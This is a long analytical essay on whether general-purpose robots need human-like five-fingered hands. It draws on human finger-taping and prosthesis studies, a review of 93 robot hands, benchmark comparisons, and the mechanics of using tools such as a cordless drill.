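The difference between free and taped fingers was small enough to be due to chance. Taping clearly slowed people down only in grips that use the tips of the thumb and one or two fingers. According to figures cited by Montagnani and colleagues, these grips make up 11% of a house maid's grasps and 25% of a machinist's. So independent fingers help a little in housework and more in a workshop, but people could still work without them in both settings.

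The splints stopped the fingers from moving independently but left them in place, and four taped fingers make a wide, soft, sensitive pad that few grippers can match. The Southampton test also mainly measures gripping, so it gives little idea of how well someone with taped fingers could roll a screw into position or shift a pen in the hand.

People who have lost part of a hand are slowed down much more. In *Restoring natural upper limb movement through a wrist prosthetic module*, seven standard tasks took 73 seconds with an intact left hand. With a prosthesis on the other side, they took 331 seconds if the wrist could rotate and 516 seconds if it couldn't. Writing was only slightly slower with the prosthesis and rotating wrist than with the intact hand (35 seconds against 27), but picking up small objects took 93 seconds instead of 9. Wrist rotation didn't help with moving large, heavy objects.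 The tests differ from those used for splints, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a slowdown of four and a half times is far more than taping healthy fingers together causes. Lost feeling and poor control probably account for much of the difference.

### How people make up for a poor hand

Much of this success comes from the rest of the body. Montagnani and colleagues tracked people's movements and found that those with taped fingers turned their trunks and raised their shoulders more to turn a page than those with free fingers did. People with prostheses do the same to a greater degree, which can cause pain and overuse injuries over the years. A robot would not suffer these injuries, but it does need space to swing its arm and enough joints to reach the same pose, and it may have neither when working under a sink.

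People with one missing hand get even more help from their other hand. Capsi-Morales and her colleagues note that they tend to do tasks with the intact hand and use the prosthesis mostly for support. When someone opens a jar with a hook, the hook may only be keeping the jar still while the five fingers of the other hand do the difficult part. A robot with two hooks would not have those fingers. The Cybathlon's rule about blue objects only partly addresses this, because several tasks still let competitors use both hands.

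Xu's victory also took a lot of preparation. She began training with the team in January 2023, and by October 2024 she was practising two or three times a week, for three or four hours each time, in a copy of the course at her home. At the rehearsal in Zurich, the clothes pegs differed from the ones she had practised with and kept slipping, so she had to give up the task. Her engineers then adjusted the gripper's force and angle before the qualifying round. A robot that needed its gripper adjusted for each new kind of clothes peg would not be general-purpose in any useful sense, although a softer or more adaptable two-finger gripper might not have needed the adjustment.

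In remote operation, a person supplies the intelligence but has to act through the robot's arms and hands, without the help of their own body. Surgeons routinely do very fine work this way, such as stitching tissue and tying knots, using robotic instruments that end in two small jaws on a jointed wrist. But they work in favourable conditions, with a magnified view, needles and thread suited to the instruments, and a bedside assistant who changes the tools.

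People who operate general-purpose robots work under worse conditions. In Brooks's essay, Benjie Holson lists what was and wasn't working in 2025. Operators could fold towels and T-shirts, because folding takes only pinching, pulling and letting go, and tolerates errors of 1 to 3 cm. They generally couldn't do tasks that depend on touch, finer positioning or feeling force at the wrist. Even when the robot had many fingers, operators found it hard to do more than open and close the hand.

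An operator who can only open and close a hand gains little from its five fingers, mostly because the controls are too limited. With sensor gloves, Shin and Jung's operators could plug in a phone even though they couldn't feel what the robot's fingers touched. So Holson's list shows how much people can do with an open-and-close hand, but it doesn't rule out that they could do more with a better-controlled one.

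### When more fingers help people

*Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* (Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 17-year-old and his mother, who both have a fully working extra finger between the thumb and index finger. Scans showed that the son's extra finger has its own muscles and nerves, and that his brain controls it separately from his other fingers. Both he and his mother could pinch objects between the extra finger and any other finger, and they moved their hands as fast as people with five fingers did.

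To see whether the finger was useful, the team had them play a video game with six boxes that moved up and down at different speeds. The player had to press the matching key whenever a box reached its target. Over five days of practice, the pair did as well with six fingers of one hand as with five fingers of one hand and one of the other.

The game favours six fingers because it has six keys. The result shows that people can coordinate an extra finger without any loss elsewhere, so more fingers aren't necessarily harder to control, but it doesn't show how many ordinary tasks would benefit. The extra finger's position also matters. It sits on a joint like a thumb's, so these hands come close to having the two opposable thumbs that Fabisch and colleagues suggest for robots.

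In *An EMG Interface for the Control of Motion and Compliance*, people wore a robotic sixth finger that closed against their ring and little fingers. With one hand, they could then hold a bottle while unscrewing its cap, or turn a door handle while carrying a heavy bag. People with both hands free would rarely need to do either task this way, which suggests that the extra finger is most useful when the other hand is busy or missing.

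Typing and piano playing also call for several fingers at once, but for speed. *DigiArm* (2026) presents a prosthetic hand with separately controlled fingers and adjustable spacing between them, because its designers think existing prostheses serve these activities poorly. A single metal prong can press any key on a keyboard, but it can't play a five-note chord. Playing chords is one of the few cases where a simple end effector can't do the task at all, rather than just doing it slowly, though few manual jobs involve it.

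Bullock, Feix and Dollar (2015), in *Human precision manipulation workspace*, measured how much extra fingers restrict an object's movement by having people move round objects 50 and 80 mm across with their fingertips. People could move the objects through less than half as much space with five fingers as with two. Feix, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Number of Digits on Human Precision Manipulation Workspaces*, looked at each direction separately and found that two fingers gave the widest range in five of the six directions of movement and rotation. But people using two fingers couldn't control one of the rotations, as the mechanics of two fingertips would predict, so Feix and colleagues suggest that three may be best overall.

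People don't choose their grips only for range of movement, though. *Predicting precision grip grasp locations on three-dimensional objects* cites an experiment by Cesari and Newell in which people could pick up cubes however they liked. They used the thumb and one finger for cubes smaller than 2.5 cm, and added fingers as the cubes got bigger. Presumably they were giving up some movement for a firmer hold. The range experiments also counted only the fingers touching the object, although all five were available. A person with five fingers can pinch with two and bring in the others when the load increases, which someone with a two-finger gripper can't do.

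### Is touch the missing ingredient?

These comparisons concern the hand's shape and movement. Brooks thinks humanoid companies are neglecting touch, which he considers more important. The inner skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others respond to gentle indentation or stretching of the skin. Muscles and tendons also provide information about force.

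Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from enormous amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the data into a form that kept the information each task needed. For speech and images, they could draw on decades of work on recording and transmitting sound and pictures for people. Nobody has an equivalent way of recording, storing and replaying touch, and video of hands at work doesn't capture it. He concludes that a robot trained on such video won't become dexterous, however closely its hand resembles a human one.

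He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and the same task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and goes back to the box. She eventually gets a match, fumbles it into position and lights it.

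Her hand had the same shape and muscles both times, so the delay must come from the loss of feeling. This is strong evidence that five well-controlled fingers are not enough for quick, delicate work. It is weaker evidence that touch is necessary, since she did light the match. She also wasn't entirely without touch, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

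A reader signing as Oliver drew nearly the opposite lesson in a comment under the essay. He wrote that the woman had relied on her fingertips all her life but needed only about 20 seconds to work out how to do without them. He expected her to become about as good as before with practice. He also said that his own group's soft robot hands manipulate objects robustly for long periods without any sensors.

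The video ends after one success, so it doesn't show whether practice would close the gap. Oliver's robots show that soft materials can replace touch in some manipulation, but they don't show that a soft hand could pick one match out of a full box. Oliver agrees that sensing will eventually matter for dexterity and accepts Brooks's wider analysis, but he disputes how much a person's first attempt with numb fingers can prove.

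Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that in videos she handles objects very differently from the way factory work or nursing requires. Her case shows that a person can do a great deal without touch, but not that they can do every manual job, which is the standard Brooks applies to humanoid robots.

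Prosthesis users still feel some of what their device touches, so they are not a clean test of life without touch either. A shoulder cable lets its wearer feel how far the device has opened and how hard it is gripping. Vibrations also travel through the socket, the part that fits over the arm. In *Tactile Perception in Upper Limb Prostheses* (2024), people wearing a purely cosmetic hand could tell which of its fingers something had touched, but they did worse with more complex, soft, jointed hands. Part of the success of hooks and simple grippers may therefore come from transmitting touch better rather than needing less of it.

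Brooks's example of a job that needs touch is reaching into a bag pocket he can't see into and pulling out the right object. The Cybathlon's bag task is very similar. In 2020, three teams had prostheses that gave the user some sensory feedback, and none of them did especially well at it. In 2024, Xu was the only competitor to complete it, using a camera and a light at the base of her gripper's fingers. Software trained on more than 5,000 pictures recognised the four kinds of object in the bag, small lights showed her which way to move, and a buzzer signalled when to close the gripper. So sight can replace touch when there are only a few known objects and the camera can see them. In the final, the object she needed was sometimes buried under others, and the search left her with 150 seconds for the last three tasks.

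## Do more human-like robot hands show more skill in tests?

Fabisch and colleagues reviewed published work on robot hands, which provides evidence separate from the trials with people. They searched two databases in May 2025 and kept 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025, which together used 93 different hands. For each hand, they recorded the fingers, joints, motors and sensors, and the kinds of task it performed in the papers.

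### Breadth and depth of skill

Because the papers used different tasks, Fabisch and colleagues sorted the tasks with a taxonomy by Aaron Dollar, who worked with Liarokapis on four-motor hands. The taxonomy classifies tasks by what the hand does, whatever the task's purpose, using yes-or-no questions: whether the hand is touching anything, whether it is gripping the object or only pushing or supporting it, whether anything is moving, whether the object moves relative to the hand, and whether the points of contact shift as it does so. This gives 15 categories. Pushing a coin, turning a doorknob and writing with a pen fall into different ones, and any kind of hand could in principle perform tasks in all 15.

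The review scores hands in two ways. Breadth is the number of categories in which a hand has shown a skill, so a hand that pushes coins, turns doorknobs and carries trays has breadth. Depth applies only to in-hand manipulation and is the number of independent ways, up to six, in which the hand has moved an object. A hand that only turns a cube in its fingers has some depth if it can turn any side to the top.

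To see whether complex hands score higher, Fabisch and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, or rho). It ranks the hands by a feature such as number of fingers, ranks them again by breadth, and compares the two orders. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The table shows the results per hand, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

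| Feature of the hand | Breadth (89–93 hands) | Depth, contacts shifting (30–31 hands) | Depth, contacts fixed (14–15 hands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.61) | 0.28 (−0.09 to 0.61) | 0.07 (−0.50 to 0.53) |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.64) | 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.67) | 0.29 (−0.31 to 0.76) |
| Actuators | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.67) | 0.03 (−0.58 to 0.61) |

All three features are significantly associated with greater breadth, but none is significantly associated with depth. Fabisch and colleagues conclude that mechanically more complex hands tend to have a wider range of skills, but that in-hand manipulation doesn't benefit from a human-like design.

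### How weak the evidence on depth is

The conclusion about in-hand manipulation is stronger than the data support. By the formula the review uses, a correlation is significant only if ρ reaches about 0.36 in a sample of 31 hands, or about 0.51 in a sample of 15, so a real correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. Fabisch and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests they ran, which is good practice but makes a real effect even easier to miss. After that correction, the link between actuators and depth had a p-value of 0.057, just above their 0.05 threshold.

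The number of actuators correlates slightly more strongly with depth (0.40) than with breadth (0.37). Only the correlation with breadth is statistically significant, mainly because it is based on three times as many hands. So the review can't show that extra motors help with breadth but not with depth. Its data are consistent with almost no correlation with depth, but also with one stronger than any it found for breadth.

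Depth is also a crude measure, because a hand that nudges a block a few millimetres gets the same credit for that direction as one that moves it several centimetres. Fabisch and colleagues accept that human-like hands might do better on a measure such as range of motion. They also note that most papers moved objects in only one to three ways, so the complex hands rarely came near their limits.

Fabisch and colleagues' better evidence is the individual simple hands, with one to four motors, that move an object in three or more ways. These show that such movement doesn't strictly require a human-like hand. But the researchers decided to look for these hands only after seeing the correlations, and a few chosen successes don't show what simple hands can usually do.

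### Why complex hands may look broader than they are

The correlation with breadth is statistically solid, but it reflects what researchers chose to demonstrate. A laboratory that has built a hand with 20 motors has good reason to show it doing many different things, while one that works with a gripper may never film it rolling a ball along a table, even if the gripper can do it.

Fabisch and colleagues checked a related problem, that popular hands might be credited with more categories because they appear in more papers. The correlations were similar whether they counted each hand once or each paper separately. This check accounts for the number of papers but not for the choice of tasks in each one. Fabisch and colleagues also argue that gaps in testing make the correlation look weaker than it is. This is right if the gaps affect all hands equally, but if researchers test simple hands more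 narrowly than complex ones, the gaps make the correlation look stronger.

Some scoring rules also favour complex hands. The review credits every hand with resting and with holding an object still, which doesn't change the ranking. But it also credits any hand that can lie flat with supporting an object on its open palm, whether or not a paper showed this. Any hand that has touch sensing and can wrap around a cylinder is credited with sliding along a handrail. The handrail rule builds part of the reported link between touch sensing and breadth into the scores. Fabisch and colleagues doubt that their results on sensing mean much, partly because so few papers used touch to perform a skill.

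The review excluded papers that showed only simple pinching, which removed many of the narrowest grippers and probably weakened the correlation with breadth. It also excluded soft fingers and suction devices, so it has no data on how those compare with other designs. Its advice to pursue softness instead of copying the number of fingers therefore rests on other research, not on these 93 hands.

Finally, the review recorded whether a hand had shown a skill but not how well. A hand that turned a doorknob once counted the same as one that did it every time. I doubt the whole correlation came from choices about testing and scoring, but nobody can tell from these data how much of it did.

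### Are three fingers enough?

Fabisch and colleagues suggest that three fingers may be a good compromise between simplicity and versatility. They cite measurements in which only three fingers supplied force in most human grasps, while the others made fine adjustments. They also cite work in which the three-fingered BarrettHand gripped tools so that they were ready for use, and one finger opposing two others could pick up a cloth, fold it and trace its edge.

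They pose this suggestion as a question for future research, and it doesn't come from their correlations. Most of the hands in the review have either two fingers or five, so the result for fingers mainly compares those two kinds. It provides little evidence on whether a three-fingered hand would benefit from a fourth or fifth finger.

In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by locking joints on one five-fingered hand, the ORCA. They compared four versions: a thumb and index finger (5 degrees of freedom), three fingers (7), five fingers that could bend but not spread sideways (11), and five fingers that could do both (16). The arm, motors and control software stayed the same, and one operator wearing motion-tracking gloves controlled all four versions.

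The operator attempted 12 manipulation tasks, such as using scissors and removing a screw, and six grasping tasks. For each task, the operator had five practice attempts and then usually 20 recorded ones. Completing the task counted for 80% of the score, and speed relative to people counted for 20%.

All four versions could grasp all six objects. Adding a third finger improved the grasping scores substantially, mostly by making the hold steadier. Going from three fingers to five without sideways movement added little. Sideways movement made more difference in manipulation. Only certain versions could do some tasks, including one with chopsticks, mainly because those tasks required the thumb or several fingers to move sideways. The versions performed about equally well with the scissors, the screw and a pinching task. None could reliably do the hardest tasks, which required turning an object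 continuously without dropping it.

This agrees with one of the review's less prominent results. If someone randomly picks one hand with sideways finger joints and one without, the first is 48 percentage points more likely than the second to cover more categories. Together, the two studies suggest that designers should consider sideways movement before adding a fourth or fifth finger.

The experiment may still understate how well simple devices can perform. It used a human-like hand with three fingers locked rather than a purpose-built gripper, and the three-finger version kept the human layout instead of spacing the fingers evenly. Liconti and colleagues acknowledge that their objects suit human-like hands. One person controlled every version, so the results may partly reflect what that person found easy.

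### Other hands on the same tasks

Comparisons between separately designed hands are easier to find but harder to interpret, because the hands differ in several ways at once. In *CRAFT*, Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their own five-fingered hand, which has soft joints, with the rigid four-fingered LEAP hand. They fitted both with the same type of motor and held the arm still in a good position, so the operators controlled only the fingers. Twenty students operated the hands, ten with each, and every student tried once to pick up each of five objects.

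The CRAFT and LEAP hands both lifted a wine glass every time, although users took more than twice as long with LEAP, the rigid hand. With an egg, CRAFT succeeded in 90% of trials and LEAP in 60%. With a raspberry and a corn chip, CRAFT succeeded every time, while LEAP often crushed them and succeeded in 60% of trials. LEAP also did worse with a solid ball, which Lin and colleagues attribute to LEAP's bulk.

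They attribute the results with fragile objects to soft joints, which is plausible, since an extra rigid finger wouldn't stop a hand from crushing a raspberry. So the number of fingers probably isn't why the five-fingered hand did better. The numbers are also small. If two hands were equally good, a gap as large as ten successes to six would still appear by chance about 9% of the time. The students also knew beforehand how the hands differed, which may have made those using the rigid hand more cautious.

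The shape of the contact surfaces also matters. In *PACT* (2026), three hands each grasped ten household objects five times. The "tip-only" hand, which never formed a continuous surface around an object, succeeded in 32% of trials. A soup can slipped between its fingers in four out of five trials. *PACT* attributes this to poor contact rather than a lack of strength.

Making a hand less human-like can help. *From Power to Precision* (2025) gives a multi-fingered hand flat contact surfaces and fingers that can close in parallel, like those of an ordinary gripper. Its policy succeeded in 64% of precision grasps, compared with 54% for an earlier method, and did about as well as that method on firm, whole-hand grasps.

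Simulations allow many more trials. *DexMachina* (2025) uses them to compare six kinds of hand on four long two-handed tasks, such as picking up a waffle iron, turning it over and opening and closing its lid in mid-air. The larger hands with a motor for every joint learned faster and did best. The Allegro hand, which looks less human than most of the others, was "surprisingly capable" because its long fingers held objects steadily. Among three hands of similar size, the one with motor-driven fingertips and a folding palm did best on average. Degrees of freedom mattered more in these tests than closeness to human size, but *DexMachina* warns that the larger hands would do worse with small things such as tweezers.

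*ISyHand* (2025) also suggests that a movable palm helps. In a simulated test of turning a cube repeatedly, its hand managed a median of 70 successful turns in a row with a jointed palm and 60 with a flat one. The LEAP and Allegro hands managed 71 and 69 after equally long training. The jointed-palm hand learned fastest at first, so a shorter experiment would have made it look much better than the others.

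### When the software decides the winner

Changing a hand's controller can matter more than changing the hand itself. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) compares ways of controlling the same five-fingered hand, the Sharpa Wave, on tasks that included turning objects in the hand and using a hammer, a brush and a screwdriver. A new method succeeded in 67% to 87% of trials on tasks where the older teleoperation methods almost always failed. Similarly, in *TypeTele*, operators couldn't complete tasks with scissors and a spray bottle when software simply copied their finger movements, but they could when it drew on a library of suitable hand postures.

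Test results for grippers depend on the learning system as much as results for hands do. Zhang, Zell and Martius (2026), in *Belt-Finger*, put motor-driven soft belts on the fingers of a two-finger gripper, so that it can slide a held object about 45 mm, tilt it through 85° and roll it continuously. They trained three learning systems on 150 demonstrations of each of five tasks. In 20 attempts at picking up a tea bag and inserting it, one system never succeeded and the other two succeeded 85% of the time, so a test of only the first system might have wrongly suggested that the gripper couldn't do the task.

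Software can also change which hand performs best. In *Morphometric Imitation*, Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) compared hands with three, four and five fingers in simulation. They used recordings of people picking up, and sometimes turning, ten objects, including a hammer, a light bulb and a wineglass. Software first retargeted each recording to the robot hand. A learning algorithm then refined the movement, and the team tested it in 2,048 simulated attempts per object. They did this with six retargeting methods, keeping the learning algorithm the same. The table gives the average success rates.

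| Retargeting method | Dex3, three fingers | Allegro, four fingers | Sharpa Wave, five fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexPilot | 17.3% | 39.1% | 27.3% |
| AnyTeleop | 19.1% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Position | 39.8% | 68.2% | 33.7% |
| Contact-Aware PyRoki | 33.3% | 25.5% | 56.2% |
| OmniRetarget | 53.2% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| Morphometric | 82.5% | 69.9% | 91.8% |

The four-fingered hand did best with four of the six methods, though by very little with AnyTeleop, and the five-fingered hand did best with the other two. With the Position method, the five-fingered hand was the worst of the three. Success rates varied widely from object to object, so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences between the hands.

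The team's own method gave the highest success rates for all three hands, so its results are the best guide to what the hands can do. With that method, the five-fingered hand beat the three-fingered one by about nine percentage points, but the three-fingered hand beat the four-fingered Allegro by a larger margin. Sadjadpour and colleagues explain that the Allegro's thick fingers tended to hit the table, while the three-fingered hand's slimmer fingers had room to get under or inside objects.

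They also point out that the ranking follows each hand's similarity to a human hand. But the test partly measured imitation, because the algorithm started from human movements and earned more reward when the number of fingers touching the object matched the human example, to the extent that the hand had enough fingers. A three-fingered hand might do better with a grasp nobody had demonstrated. On a real robot, the team tested only the five-fingered hand, which succeeded in 89.3% of 300 trials.

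### Why covering every grasp is not the same as doing the work

Makers of robot hands often report how many grasps from a standard list their hand can form. The usual list, by Thomas Feix and colleagues, contains 33 ways people hold things with one hand, such as wrapping the fingers round a thick bottle or gripping a card between two fingers. Lin and colleagues report that CRAFT can form all 33, while RUKA, an earlier human-like hand, can form 29. They say RUKA fails at the other four because its fingers can't move sideways.

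The score helps find movements that a human-like hand is missing, but it is a poor measure of how much a hand can do. The list defines grasps partly by the position of the thumb and by which fingers act together, so a device without those parts fails even if it holds the object securely. A three-fingered hand can't form a four-finger grip on a rod, but it may still be able to pick up the rod and put it where it belongs.

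To avoid this, Liconti and colleagues grouped similar grasps by object and scored whether the hand picked the object up and moved it. By that measure, even the version with just a thumb and index finger could grasp every object. A hand that looks very limited when testers count human postures can therefore look quite capable when they count objects lifted.

The grasp score also covers only part of a task. The list includes the three-finger grip that people use to hold a pen, and a hand gets the point if it holds the pen properly. The score doesn't measure whether the hand can pick the pen up from a table and move it into that grip, write with it, or avoid dropping it. CRAFT has a perfect grasp score, but its users failed to pick up the egg in one trial out of ten, even though the arm was already in a good position.

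### What a decisive comparison would need

To find out whether human likeness itself helps, researchers would have to compare hands with the same arm and wrist, similar strength and size, and the same soft covering and touch sensors. The comparison should include a good parallel-jaw gripper and hands with three or four evenly spaced or opposed fingers, not just a human-like hand with some joints locked.

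Control is harder to equalise, because using identical software for every hand can favour the hand it suits best, as the retargeting results show. It would be fairer to give each hand the same amount of engineering, training data and practice, and to allow a different method of doing the task with each. Fabisch and colleagues recommend testing hands under human control separately from robots acting on their own. In the human-controlled tests, each operator should use every hand, in varying order, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between hands.

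Tests that compare robot hands should use tasks from real jobs, chosen in advance by someone other than the hands' designers, because a list of human grasps would favor human-like hands and a list of boxes to move would favor grippers. Each task should be judged by its result, such as a tight screw or a shirt on its hanger, regardless of how the robot held the object. The testers should also record time, damage and requests for help. A second round could allow special tools and rearranged workplaces, with their cost included, because many buyers would have that option.

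Such a test would also need far more trials than most of these experiments had. Reliably distinguishing a hand that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 200 trials with each. Ten or twenty trials can show that a hand is very bad at a task, but rarely which of two good hands is better.

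## Does a world built for human hands call for a human-like hand?

Most humanoid makers base their case for human-like hands on the robot's surroundings, which people have filled with things to grip, turn, press and squeeze, rather than on comparisons between hands. "The world was built for humans," Figure's founder says in TIME's *Brett Adcock*, and he reasons that a robot able to interact with it as people do could automate a huge range of tasks. When Tesla showed its first Optimus prototype, it called a five-fingered hand necessary because the robot would work with human tools in human environments, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022). Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robot maker, makes the strongest claim. Its marketing chief writes in *"How to Create a GPR" Part 1* that nobody can build a truly general-purpose humanoid "without dexterous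 human-like hands".

None of the companies sets the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

- People have shaped workplaces and tools for human hands.
- Using those workplaces and tools takes a hand of similar form.
- Changing them would cost more than building such a hand.

Tools fit human hands, but they don't necessarily require them. A light switch suits a fingertip, yet people whose hands are full use an elbow. Sanctuary AI overlooks this distinction when it concludes that because tools are designed for our hands, anything using them needs human-like hands. A few lines later it calls such hands "a gigantic advantage", which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

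Chris Paxton argues in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* that a two-finger gripper isn't enough for using tools, turning objects in the hand, handling long or thin things, or holding objects of widely varying mass very steadily. He adds that even door handles can be difficult for two fingers. This is a practitioner's judgement, without trials behind it, and it supports more independent movement rather than five fingers specifically. Fortune (2022) reported that a roboticist named Yeung made the opposite point about Optimus, saying there was a reason why warehouse robots use pinchers with two or three fingers. That is true of warehouses, where most of the work is picking things up, but it is weak evidence about tool use.

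The companies now put more emphasis on a second argument, that a human form helps robots learn from people. On a call with investors, Tesla (2026) gave this as one of the main reasons for Optimus's human form. The argument is about training data, so it could hold even if every tool had a flat handle made for a gripper.

### Eight objects and what they demand

The easiest way to judge whether objects made for people require a human-like hand is to consider them one at a time. The table lists the minimum capabilities needed to use each of eight objects and the simplest device that could provide them. The entries are based on mechanics rather than trials, and they assume that the device is well controlled and can work slowly.

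| Object | Contacts and motions needed | Simplest device |
|---|---|---|
| Lever handle | One contact pressing down, then a push or pull on the door | A rigid hook |
| Round knob | Two opposed contacts, and a turn about the knob's axis | A parallel-jaw gripper on a rotating wrist |
| Scissors | One contact inside each loop, moving together and apart | Two slim fingers |
| Spray bottle | A hold on the neck, and a separate pull on the trigger | Three fingers, or two grippers |
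| Cordless drill | A hold that resists pushes and twists in every direction, and a separate pull on the trigger | A palm and three fingers |
| Keyboard | One contact pressing each key | One rigid prong |
| Buttoned shirt | Two contacts on the button and two on the cloth, then a new hold once the button is through | Two grippers |
| Work glove, to wear | A finger to fill each finger of the glove | A five-fingered hand |

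Even if Paxton is right about door handles, that isn't an argument for more fingers. A gripper may well struggle to grasp a thin metal lever firmly, but opening the door doesn't require a grasp. A hook can press the lever down and then pull from behind it.

A round knob does need a grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a squeeze of 45 newtons, each pad can apply up to 22.5 newtons of sideways force. On a knob 5 cm across, two pads can therefore apply about 1.1 newton-metres of torque as the arm's wrist turns. Polished brass with less than half that friction would reduce the torque by more than half, so the pads might not turn a stiff latch. Rubber pads or a harder squeeze would help more than extra fingers.

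Scissors have one moving joint, like a parallel-jaw gripper, but flat pads squeezing the loops from outside can only close the blades. To open them, the fingers have to fit inside the loops and push outwards. People also press the loops slightly sideways to keep the blades tight against each other, and a gripper that only moves straight in and out can't do this for a loose pair. In Liconti and colleagues' trials, a thumb and index finger handled scissors about as well as five fingers did. This is evidence against needing more than two fingers, but because those two had five degrees of freedom between them, it doesn't show that fingers without joints would be enough.

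A two-fingered gripper could work a spray bottle by putting one pad behind the neck and the other on the trigger, but it would hold the bottle most loosely each time the trigger sprang forward. A third finger solves this problem because the hand can keep its hold while the trigger moves. A second gripper also solves it, but then the robot's other arm isn't free to wipe the window.

Typing takes even less of a hand. Someone using a single stick can type anything, since computers have a setting that holds down Shift for them. Tesla is developing software to operate a computer's screen because, as Elon Musk told Tesla's investors, Optimus has to know what to do at a touch screen. Touching the screen takes one fingertip, and a robot with a network connection may not need to touch it at all.

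The shirt is much harder, but probably not because of the number of fingers. People who struggle with buttons use a button hook, a wire loop on a handle that goes through the buttonhole, catches the button and pulls it back. A robot could hold the cloth in one gripper and the hook in the other. It would still be difficult to find the button in loose cloth and know whether it has gone through, which takes good touch, sight and control. Holson's dress-shirt challenge also requires at least one fastened button, and Brooks doesn't let the humanoid companies answer that another mechanism would do it better. That is a fair test of what they promise, but to decide whether the job needs a human-like hand, we have to consider other mechanisms.

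Of the objects made for human hands, only the glove strictly requires a human-like hand, because only the glove is shaped like one. But a robot wears a glove to keep out heat, dirt or chemicals, and a manufacturer can make a protective cover in any shape. The exception is a glovebox, a sealed laboratory cabinet with gloves built into its wall. A three-fingered robot could work in one, but the two empty glove fingers would get in the way.

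Lists of what a human-like hand has done can therefore mislead. In Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the robot maker 1X says its new hand can install light bulbs, zip up a jacket, use a screwdriver, plug in a USB-C charger and pick coins out of a wallet. But Min Xu closed a zip and fitted a light bulb at the Cybathlon with two fingers, and Shin and Jung's operators plugged in a phone with hands that have one motor per finger. If 1X's hand proves reliable, its advantage is that it can do all these tasks without a different trick or attachment for each.

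### The cordless drill

The drill is the best argument for a human-like hand because using it requires a strong hold and a separate movement at the same time. Suppose a robot presses the bit into a wall with 30 newtons, the bit is 10 cm above the middle of the grip, and the screw resists turning with 1 newton-metre. These are modest loads for putting up a shelf.

When a gripper holds the drill with its pads on the left and right of the handle, the wall's push on the bit acts 10 cm above the line between the pads and tips the drill about that line with a torque of 3 newton-metres. The pair of soft pads in the earlier calculation could resist only 0.27 newton-metres. If the pads are on the front and back of the handle instead, the line between them runs parallel to the bit, and the screw twists the drill about that line with nearly four times the torque the pads can resist. In either position,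 the handle turns in the gripper or forces the bit sideways in its hole.

A much stronger gripper with larger pads could hold on. Jaws moulded to the handle could also hold on, by blocking the movement instead of relying on friction, but they would fit only handles of that shape.

A human hand copes mainly by placing its contacts better. The web of skin between thumb and index finger sits high behind the handle, perhaps 2 cm below the line of the bit, so the 30-newton push produces a torque of only 0.6 newton-metres about that contact. Fingers wrapped round the front of the handle 5 cm lower can balance this with 12 newtons. Contacts on the sides of the handle, also 5 cm apart, can resist the screw's twist with 20 newtons each. All these forces are well within an ordinary person's grip strength, and none of them depends on friction.

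The trigger adds one more movement, about a centimetre of travel against a spring. One finger has to pull it while the others keep still, and that finger has to stop partway for fine speed control. The pull also presses the handle into the palm, which helps the grip slightly.

The hand therefore needs at least a palm that reaches high behind the handle, two fingers that wrap round it from opposite sides, and a third finger for the trigger. Two motors could drive the three fingers, one to hold the handle and one to pull the trigger. Boston Dynamics also gave Atlas three-fingered hands, and most human-like hands have far more than two motors.

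A drill also favours fingers arranged like ours, because its trigger sits above the place where the other fingers grip. The trigger finger has to lie above the holding fingers and face the same palm. Three fingers spaced evenly round a circle, which suit a jar lid well, would have trouble reaching the trigger.

A fourth and fifth finger make the drill easier to hold. If the lowest finger presses 8 cm below the web of the thumb instead of 5 cm, the force needed to stop the drill tipping falls from 12 newtons to 7.5. Spreading the load also means the other fingers can help keep hold of the drill if vibration shakes one contact loose, which is roughly how Mykhailyshyn and colleagues' gripper lost its grip on the heavier drill. Stronger fingers or a firmer palm could provide the same benefit.

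Someone who uses a drill all day also reverses it, changes the bit, and presses the catches that release the battery. A person can often flick the reversing switch with the thumb or index finger without putting the drill down. A three-fingered robot would probably use its other hand or push the switch against something. This takes a few extra seconds at a bench but is more awkward on a ladder when the other hand is holding a bracket.

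### What the 98.7% measures

Sanctuary AI supports its case by claiming that 98.7% of all work requires fine manipulation. It takes its definition of fine manipulation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about what jobs demand of workers. The bureau's *Gross and fine manipulation* puts the share at 98.8% for 2023, so Sanctuary AI's number probably comes from another year of the same survey.

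The share includes every worker whose important tasks involve any fine manipulation, even for less than 2% of the day, which is under ten minutes in an eight-hour shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) puts 53.0% of workers in the "occasionally" band, meaning that fine manipulation takes up between 2% and a third of their working day. That band includes 66.4% of workers in construction and extraction, and 72.4% in installation, maintenance and repair. For most workers in these trades, then, fine manipulation takes up between about ten minutes and two hours forty minutes of a shift.

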